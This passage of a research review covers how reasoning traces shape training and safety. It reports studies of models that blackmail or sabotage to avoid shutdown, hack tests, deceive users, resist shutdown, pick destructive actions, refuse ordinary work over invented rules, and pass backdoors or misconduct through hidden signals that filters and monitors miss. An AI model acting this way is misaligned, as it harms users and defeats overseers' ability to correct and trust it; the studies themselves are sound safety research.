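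Fine-tuning can also go on too long. On a smaller set of easy problems, Ding and colleagues' estimated ceiling dropped quickly once the loss on unseen traces had risen well above its minimum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 and 32 epochs of fine-tuning on the same mathematical data, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
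| MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra points from several attempts | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model trained for 32 epochs scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning but gained much less from it. Its attempts had become less varied, which leaves fewer differences to reward. Liu and colleagues restored much of its ability to improve by blending its parameters with those of the base model and resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence.

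*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed when it started after 1 epoch or after 16, and favours a checkpoint from epoch 8. Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results for Olmo3-7B from 16 epochs, without any reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore need to stop earlier if reinforcement learning comes next. These counts aren't a general rule, since an epoch can be a thousand examples or a million.

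*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) questions the common assumption that the model with the best score after fine-tuning will also be best after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues report that loss on unseen traces and pass@k with a large *k* are better predictors. Still, among Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess models, those with higher scores after fine-tuning generally did better at the end of training, as did those that mentioned fewer illegal moves in their reasoning.

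For some models, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning does more harm than good. Yu and colleagues describe several cases, mainly among models that process images as well as text. In one study, fine-tuning helped later reinforcement learning when the base model was weak but could hurt when it was strong. Llama 3.2 3B, a clear example of a weak base model, reached only 3.0 points with reinforcement learning alone in Ding and colleagues' tests.

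### Mixed training and a faulty comparison

Another option is to combine fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage, so that the model learns from expert traces and its own attempts together. Several papers reported that such mixed methods beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the fine-tuned models used for comparison.

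To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. With one memory-saving setting, a bug in the widely used DeepSpeed library kept only the first piece and silently dropped the rest. Another bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 1,000 response tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second.

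Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods on mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |

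The bugs don't explain every reported advantage. SRFT, the best mixed method for Qwen, had looked better partly because its developers used poor settings for the fine-tuned model they compared it with. SRFT also kept a lead on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5% against 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues reran only two mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Ding and colleagues also got better results from fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but they gave that approach far more traces.

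The gap is widest for Llama, which had little mathematics in its pretraining data. After fine-tuning, it earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning. Under the mixed methods it started near zero, so reinforcement learning had almost no successful attempts to strengthen.

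## Can reasoning data teach a model to follow rules?

Most of the traces described so far end in an answer that a program can check. Developers also want models to follow rules of conduct, such as when to refuse a request. They have usually taught these rules with examples of good responses, or with ratings that reward good responses over bad ones. A written policy may guide the raters, but the training data doesn't include it, so the model has to infer the rules from the ratings.

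In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that trains a model on reasoning about the policy it is meant to follow. OpenAI used it for o1 and the rest of its o-series.

### A policy the model has to remember

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give a reasoning model a request together with the part of the written policy that covers it, and have the model reason about the policy before it responds.
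3. Have a judge model that also has the policy score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the policy from the prompt, but keep the reasoning that refers to it.
5. Fine-tune the helpful model on these examples.
6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as a reward.

Take the harmless request "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The wording of the policy and the trace below is invented:

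| | When the model writes the example | In the finished training example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Refuse to help anyone hurt people. Answer ordinary technical questions. | Deleted |
| Request | How can I kill a Python process? | Unchanged |
| Reasoning | The policy on violence is about hurting people. A process is a running program, so I should answer. | Unchanged |
| Answer | The command that stops the program | Unchanged |

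During fine-tuning, the model has to predict a sentence about the policy on violence from a prompt that contains no policy. It can do this reliably only if its parameters store the rule. STaR likewise removed its hints before training. No human has to write or label the traces.

Three months earlier, OpenAI had argued against training a chain of thought to follow company policy. The method is hard to reconcile with that argument, because step 5 trains the model to imitate reasoning that cites the policy. This training makes careful-sounding traces weaker evidence that the model behaves carefully.

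### Refusing the right requests

A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so a fair test also includes harmless requests. OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with the older GPT-4o in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release:

| Test | Success means | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | No unsafe content | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users | No unsafe content | 94.5% | 98% |
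| Harmful requests with images | No unsafe content | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | The model helps | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless requests with images | The model helps | 48% | 96% |

o1 improved on both kinds of request, with one small decline. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because o1 is a different model and also has time to think. In one example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to pay for a porn site without the police finding out. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, checks it against the policy and refuses. A model that has to answer at once can't do the decoding first. Such attempts to get around a model's safety training are called jailbreaks.

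A model that recalls a policy from memory can also make a new kind of mistake, applying a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI had GPT-4o check 102,443 responses from the o1 family, with their chains of thought, for signs of deception. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those (fewer than one in a thousand of all the responses) the model had withheld something because of an imaginary rule. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model recalled that universities warn applicants about cheating with AI, decided that writing the plan would be "doping", and refused. Its trace still has the form that the training rewards, in which the model finds a rule, applies it and refuses.

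### How ordinary reasoning data weakens refusals

Training on traces about mathematics and science can undo a model's safety training, even when the traces contain nothing harmful. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and two models fine-tuned from it. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. The share was 60.4% for s1.1, a version of Muennighoff and colleagues' model trained on a thousand reasoning traces, and 29.5% for Ye and colleagues' *LIMO* model, trained on 817 examples. The loss of safety therefore depends heavily on the data, even when the datasets are about the same size.

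The harm is sometimes minor. One question is what "the f word" is in Spanish, and the scoring model marked the correct answer as hate speech.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that reasoning models answer harmful requests even though they remember what they learned about harm. Yong and Bach asked a range of reasoning models whether each of 313 harmful requests was safe, and the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But when given the requests directly, the same models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of them, compared with under 5% for the models they were built from.

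In many of these cases the model finds an excuse in its reasoning. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1 supposes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggests this. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for common excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. Excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model complied with a harmful request, depending on the model, so they don't explain many of the failures.

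To test whether the excuses matter, the researchers stopped a trace at each one and had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. They then compared the model's internal activity after each version. The excuses pushed the activity towards compliance and away from a pattern linked to recognising harm, while the replacements had almost no effect on either.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced R1's 7-billion-parameter student to leave its thinking section empty, which raised its rate of safe answers on a similar set of requests from 36.4% to 99.7%. The model could still refuse, but usually didn't if it reasoned first.

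The loss of safety probably comes from training on reasoning without safety training, not from reasoning itself. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, warns that distillation and other later training can weaken safety, yet its three safest models are all reasoning models. In Jiang and colleagues' test, R1 gave safe answers to 84.7% of the requests, while its 32-billion-parameter student did so for 50.5%. R1 had a round of safety training that its students did not.

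### Small datasets that repair the damage

SafeChain is also the name of a dataset that Jiang and colleagues made to restore safety. They took 50,000 requests, some harmful and some not, and had R1's 70-billion-parameter student answer each one five times. They kept a request only if a safety classifier judged all five responses safe, and paired it with one of the five chosen at random, which gave 40,000 examples.

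This filter favours requests that the model already handles well. A request that the model responds to safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing, compared with 3% for one it responds to safely half the time. The filter therefore removes most of the hard cases, from which a student would learn the most.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, used a method closer to OpenAI's. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. R1 reasoned about each request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, for use of the right rules and for sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources. They compared the two datasets on R1's 7-billion-parameter student:

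| Safety data | Examples | Safe responses | Average on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, random sample | 1,000 | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, all | 40,000 | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1, answers without reasoning | 1,000 | 79.2% | Not reported |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Training on a thousand traces that cite a policy improved safety far more than training on 40,000 that don't. The reasoning accounts for 14 points of the gain, since training on the same answers without it reached only 79.2%. Wang and colleagues also report that the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B chat model scores 80.7%, 35 points more than the student did before this safety training. Not all of that gap is due to reasoning training, because DeepSeek built the student from a mathematics base model, not from the chat model. The results for s1.1 and *LIMO* are better evidence that reasoning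 training reduces safety.

Huang and colleagues call the loss of ability a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. By that measure, STAR-1's safety tax is 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter student and zero for the 32-billion-parameter student, whose average rose from 74.8% to 76.1%.

Other results are much worse. Huang and colleagues gave s1.1 five passes over 1,000 examples from SafeChain, or over 1,000 bare refusals with a short fixed thought:

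| Model | Harmful answers | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1, then SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1, then bare refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

The bare refusals made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points, although Jiang and colleagues had reported that it preserved ability. Their evidence is shaky because their scores before safety training look too low. They report 16.7% on AIME 2024 for R1's 8-billion-parameter student, while DeepSeek reported 50.4%. Wang and colleagues' independent test found a small drop at 7 billion parameters and a 4-point drop for the smallest student.

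Huang and colleagues' setup probably made the safety tax larger. They used only harmful requests, while more than half of the full SafeChain set is harmless, and their learning rate (the size of each update) was five times Wang and colleagues'. The source of the traces may matter too. SafeChain's traces come from a student of R1, and when Huang and colleagues trained another R1 student on them, it lost only 1 point on GPQA, compared with 7 for s1.1, but it also became only slightly safer. Other researchers protect ability more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

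The easiest way to avoid the damage may be to include safety examples in the reasoning data from the start. Yong and Bach added 50 STAR-1 traces to the 1,000 in s1.1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture. It refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science.

Safety data can also make a model refuse too much. STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and two models trained on it helped with 68.9% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests with a similar structure to the harmful ones and added 915 of them to the training data. The models then helped with 78.1% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, uses much the same order as OpenAI, with a short round of fine-tuning on safety reasoning and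 then reinforcement learning on requests of moderate difficulty.

### Explaining good conduct

Refusing bad requests is a fairly simple rule to follow. But a model working as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal, can also break rules without being asked to. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown.

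Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so, averaged over the three:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
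| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well and discusses why | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI behaves well throughout the second and third datasets. To produce the third, Anthropic added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception. It removed them before training, just as OpenAI removed its policy. With these instructions, the AI weighed the ethics of the choice in its responses, whereas in the earlier responses it had often ignored the chance to misbehave. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

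The advice dataset is the most surprising, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote each response and then revised it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19%.

These explanations are part of the response that a user sees. Anthropic switched off the model's private thinking in these datasets, so the results concern written reasons and not chains of thought in the strict sense. The model can't have read about the test scenarios, because Anthropic published them after it finished pretraining the model, but it could still have recognised a contrived situation as a test. If it did, a low rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

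Claude's constitution is a document of about 20,000 words on the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version moved away from a list of principles and towards explaining why Claude should act in certain ways (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Anthropic uses the constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, an interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Claude also uses it to write training data, including documents that help the model understand the constitution, conversations in which it might apply, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

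Kutasov and colleagues mixed such documents with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained on the mix as if it were pretraining text, then did a small round of ordinary chat training. The largest version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

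### Reasons or recitation

According to *AdvChain* (2025), most safety datasets are based on the assumption that a model will internalise safety by imitating safe reasoning. The model might instead learn a script of noticing an alarming word, writing that a policy forbids the request, and refusing. Either way, it would do well on a test full of obviously harmful requests.

Tests unlike the training data are more informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer kind of data instead. The advice dataset, by contrast, worked on tests that it didn't resemble. The two Claude models differ in other ways as well, but these results are the best evidence here that training on reasons carries over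 to new cases.

Harmless requests that sound harmful test more directly whether a model is following a script. A model that understood why it should refuse to help kill a person would still help kill a Python process. The models trained on STAR-1 failed on almost a third of such requests, so they had learned at least partly to react to the wording.

A model's written reasons also may not produce its decision. In Yong and Bach's repaired model, about 37% of the safe responses still contained an excuse for helping, but the model refused anyway. The safety traces had made it less compliant overall without removing the bad arguments. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that when R1 and its student models produced unsafe reasoning about a harmful request, the answer was still safe 39% of the time.

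Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. They found that models which recalled its contents better also blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately, which weakens this evidence. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests they had partly learned facts about a character called Claude.

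Training on reasons doesn't always make a model safer than training on answers alone. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary chat models, which answer without thinking first, on STAR-1, and the models were safer when trained on just the answers than on the full traces. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.5% on safety with the answers alone and 93.8% with the full traces. A plain refusal is probably enough for an obvious case, while reasons help more in a dilemma with competing goals. The form of the rules may matter as well. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that simple rules combined with example cases generalise better than long, detailed codes, and lead to fewer needless refusals.

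A sharper test would use cases where a rule and its purpose call for different responses. Suppose a model learns not to give out homework answers, because students need the practice, and a teacher then asks it for an answer key. The model would help if it had learned the reason for the rule, but refuse if it had learned only the rule.

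## Can correct-looking traces pass on bad behaviour?

OpenAI and Anthropic both taught their models good conduct by adding instructions to a prompt, generating examples and then deleting the instructions. The instructions still shaped the examples, and so the model. Bad instructions and bad habits can carry over in the same way, even when every answer in the training data is right. Researchers have found three ways for a model to pick up behaviour that a check on its training data can miss:

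- **Subliminal learning.** A teacher with some trait writes text that has nothing to do with the trait, and a student trained on that text acquires it.
- **Cheating considered and rejected.** A trace weighs up a dishonest shortcut but ends in an honest answer, and a model trained on such traces cheats more.
- **Narrow harmful data.** Bad examples in one field, such as medicine, make a model misbehave in other fields too.

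### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can learn a preference for owls from lists of numbers. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed any response that contained anything other than numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, was trained on the remaining responses without the prompt, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

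Cloud and colleagues found that misconduct can spread in the same way, through a badly behaved teacher's numbers, code or reasoning traces. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with solutions to mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each to respond harmfully in one kind of task, such as giving medical advice. Each teacher then solved 7,500 problems from MATH, and they trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, on each teacher's solutions. A judge model counted a response as misconduct if it was coherent but scored very low for safety, truthfulness and helpfulness. The misconduct rate was 6.7% for the original Llama, 83.3% for the teachers and 25.6% for the students.

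Askin and colleagues also used 1,200 varied harmless requests in place of the mathematics, and two kinds of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities:

| How the student learned | Misconduct after harmless requests | Misconduct after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on that text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
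| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

For the two methods that use the teacher's text, a second model first removed harmful responses to the harmless requests, using a stricter standard than the final test. In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the text, so the misconduct must have spread through the teacher's scores. Filtering didn't help there either. In a run with Qwen3-14B, removing 15% to 20% of the student's responses before it could learn from them left it about as badly behaved as it was without the filter.

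In another test, the teachers supplied probabilities for MATH's reference solutions. The students' misconduct rate was still 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teachers wrote the solutions themselves.

Some of the increase may come simply from training on mathematics, since *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that ordinary mathematical reasoning data can make a model behave worse. But when Askin and colleagues gave badly behaved students a well-behaved teacher, the students behaved better after training on every kind of data, including mathematics. So the teacher matters a great deal, even if it doesn't explain the whole increase.

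### Why the starting model matters

The liking for owls spread between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated requests. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on these answers, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron stayed below 10%, although it reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) did find some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker.

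Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In the summary by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The idea fits in a few lines. Suppose the student still has the original parameters, and the teacher's differ from them by δ. For a given prompt, let *J* be the matrix that says how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by η*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

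$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\,\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about.

For example, a model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is 2*a*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 0.1, so its number output becomes 0.1 and its owl preference 0.2. A student trained only to match that number output raises both parameters equally, to 0.05, which also raises its owl preference to 0.1. If the owl preference depended instead on a third parameter that didn't affect the number output, the same training would leave the student's preference at 0.

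The theorem covers only a single training step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The push towards the teacher's trait stayed weak but positive throughout training, and it helped the student acquire the trait. This is encouraging for the theory, though a digit recogniser is very different from a language model.

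### Stronger traits and fragile transfer

Subliminal learning can pass on more than simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, a kind of hidden rule called a backdoor. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the other prompts. Another teacher cheated in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Its students, also trained on numbers, cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training and at most 7.3% for control students.

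These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, passing on the French backdoor took 50 times as much data. The backdoor appeared in responses to up to 17.0% of prompts with women's names, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it depended on how many parameters LoRA added to the model. A liking for cats spread best with a small number and a liking for eagles with a larger one. Neither spread when training updated all the model's parameters. The opening prompt mattered too. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the opening prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9%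 with no opening prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. But they mainly tested whether models pick up a favourite animal, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1, the model in which Askin and colleagues saw misconduct spread. Cloud and colleagues also got stronger and more consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI hasn't published. Full fine-tuning may well protect a model against picking up a liking for cats, but nobody has shown that it protects against misconduct in general.

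### Honest answers from suspicious reasoning

A trace can also pass on bad behaviour through what it plainly says. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with the tests that its program had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expects the answer for 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program can pass only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They built the training data in four steps:

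1. Tell the model in its prompt to pass the tests, even if it has to special-case its program. It then hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten responses to each problem and select an honest one.
3. Check the results with a judge model and by hand, and remove any remaining hacks.
4. Delete the instruction from the prompt and fine-tune the same model on what is left, 146 examples in all.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training, although every program it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the hack rate fell.

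Selecting by outcome missed the problem because the filter checked only the final program, while fine-tuning also trains the model on every token of the reasoning. Half of the traces mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In the problem about three numbers, the model considers adding a condition to get around the wrong tests, then writes an honest program. With the instruction removed, the student learns to think about such tricks unprompted. One reader of the study suggested that the honest endings didn't outweigh this because the model already usually ended honestly, so it had little to learn from them and much more to learn from the unfamiliar reasoning.

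Another reader suspected that the filter had removed the problems the model tends to hack. Sampling ten responses per problem makes this less likely, because a problem is removed only if all ten are hacks. If the model hacks a problem half the time, the chance of that is only 0.1%. Even at a hack rate of 90%, the problem has a 65% chance of staying in the dataset.

To test whether this was subliminal learning, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more than when it was trained with the instruction left in, so something in the readable content of the traces affected them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the traces, and subliminal learning may have contributed there.

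The study didn't train models on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most informative comparison. If hacking still rose, the traces wouldn't be the cause. The researchers agreed with readers that this comparison would be valuable. They also predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would weaken the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

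### Bad advice in one field

Narrow harmful data is easier to recognise because the examples themselves are bad, but the damage spreads surprisingly far. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which models fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

James Chua and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in *Thought Crime* (2025). They fine-tuned models on narrow harmful behaviour with the reasoning switched off, then switched it back on for testing. The models deceived users, expressed a desire for control over people and resisted being shut down. Some traces contained open plans to trick the user. Others contained reasonable-sounding justifications for dangerous advice, such as the claim that it is safe to take several sleeping pills at once, and models monitoring the traces often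 failed to flag these. The training data contained no reasoning, so the models had produced these plans and justifications themselves, and a filter that read only traces would have had nothing to check.

Askin and colleagues found that misconduct spreads more easily between subjects than between kinds of task. A model trained to be a harmful medical tutor is likely to be a harmful finance tutor too, but less likely to write harmful summaries. Tests that cover many subjects but only one kind of request could therefore be misleading. Fine-tuning the harmful models on good examples of almost any one task in one subject brought misconduct close to zero.

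### What a filter can catch

The best check depends on how the behaviour spreads:

| Check | Subliminal learning | Cheating considered and rejected | Narrow harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare final answers with a reference | Misses it | Misses it | Works only if the harmful answers are also wrong |
| Read every example | Misses it | Finds the openly suspicious traces | Works if the reader recognises the harm |
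| Use a student with a different starting model | Usually prevents most of it | Weakens it at best | Doesn't help |
| Test the trained student | Works if the tests cover the trait | Works if the tests allow cheating | Works if the tests go beyond the original field |

Filtering can even add its own signal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that required no deletion. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, such as "wipe" or "purge". Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs.

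Part of this came from the short, abrupt style of the plans. When a teacher was trained in the same style on reversible actions, its students scored 6.9%. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, the first group scored 24.9% and the control scored 4.9%. A judge model reread 1,200 filtered plans and removed only one, and students trained on the rest were no safer.

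The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. The teacher's habit therefore affected which tasks remained, and Dang and colleagues suggest that this pattern could pass on the habit. It can't be the only cause, because the habit also spread in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter. But Long and Paulo (2026) show in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* that selection alone can be enough in principle. They used random numbers with no teacher, and changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of its training.

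Removing the suspect content doesn't reliably work either. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), two teacher models with opposite preferences had to write the same fixed numbers and could vary only details such as commas, spacing and length. Their answers were identical in 92% to 93% of cases, yet the students trained on these answers still differed, in the opposite direction from their teachers. A person reading such data could not tell which trait a student would acquire.

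If the developer knows the trait, one better option is to put the prompt that produced it back into the training examples, much as leaving the instruction in place reduced hacking in Azarbal and colleagues' study. For unknown traits, Egan and colleagues compare parameters instead of text. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that is almost the same in every copy. Suppose three datasets change a trait by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a skill by 1, 5 and 9. The skill changes more on average, but dividing each average by the variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.47 for the skill. Exaggerating the consistent change then makes the model mention the trait in unrelated answers, so a person can identify it. Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences. It assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks, which may not hold for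 a habit such as cutting corners in code.

### How closely real training matches

Within a company, the teacher and student often start from the same model. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned V3-Base on traces from an earlier version of R1 that it had also built from V3-Base. A model that trains on its own filtered attempts also shares a starting model with its teacher. R1's Qwen and Llama students started from different models than R1 did, so subliminal learning is less of a concern for them.

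The experiments are less typical in other ways. Researchers usually give the teacher one strong trait and train the student on narrow data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial datasets are larger and more varied, and may contain text related to the trait, which could make transfer stronger. They didn't test this, and present their results as proof that such transfer can happen. Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is "almost certainly" not why leading models exploit tests today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about cheating could make it cheat more, even if the developer labels the answers accurately.

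Filters also fail outside artificial experiments. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data to remove unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly. The traits include expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. DeepMind considers seven possible explanations, so the failure alone isn't evidence of subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of realistic training in which removing the episodes of reward hacking from the data didn't remove the misconduct that followed from them.

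## Does training on reasoning make it a worse record of what the model does?

Filters don't reliably keep bad behaviour out of a model, so developers also watch what the finished model does. Reading its chain of thought helps when a plan to cheat is written there plainly. But training also shapes the chain of thought, and some kinds of training make it less informative.

### Faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

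Suppose someone adds the sentence "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to a medical exam question. The right answer is B, and a model that would otherwise have chosen B now chooses A. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 questions altered in ways like this.

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. If a model answers A to a medical question because of colleagues' opinions, but its trace gives only clinical reasons, the trace is unfaithful, even if those reasons sound good.

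Monitorability depends on what an observer can detect from the trace. A monitor, usually another language model, might read many such traces and try to identify those where the colleagues' opinion changed the answer. Melody Guan and others at OpenAI proposed a score for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The score is the share of affected traces that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected traces that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

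Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought. For example, a model that thinks only in lowercase letters when instructed to has controlled its reasoning in that respect.

If a trace gives the colleagues' opinion as the reason for choosing A, a monitor can detect that influence even if the trace omits most of the computation behind the answer. A model can therefore be monitorable without being fully faithful. High controllability isn't harmful by itself, but a model that can change its written reasoning on request might also be able to leave something out.

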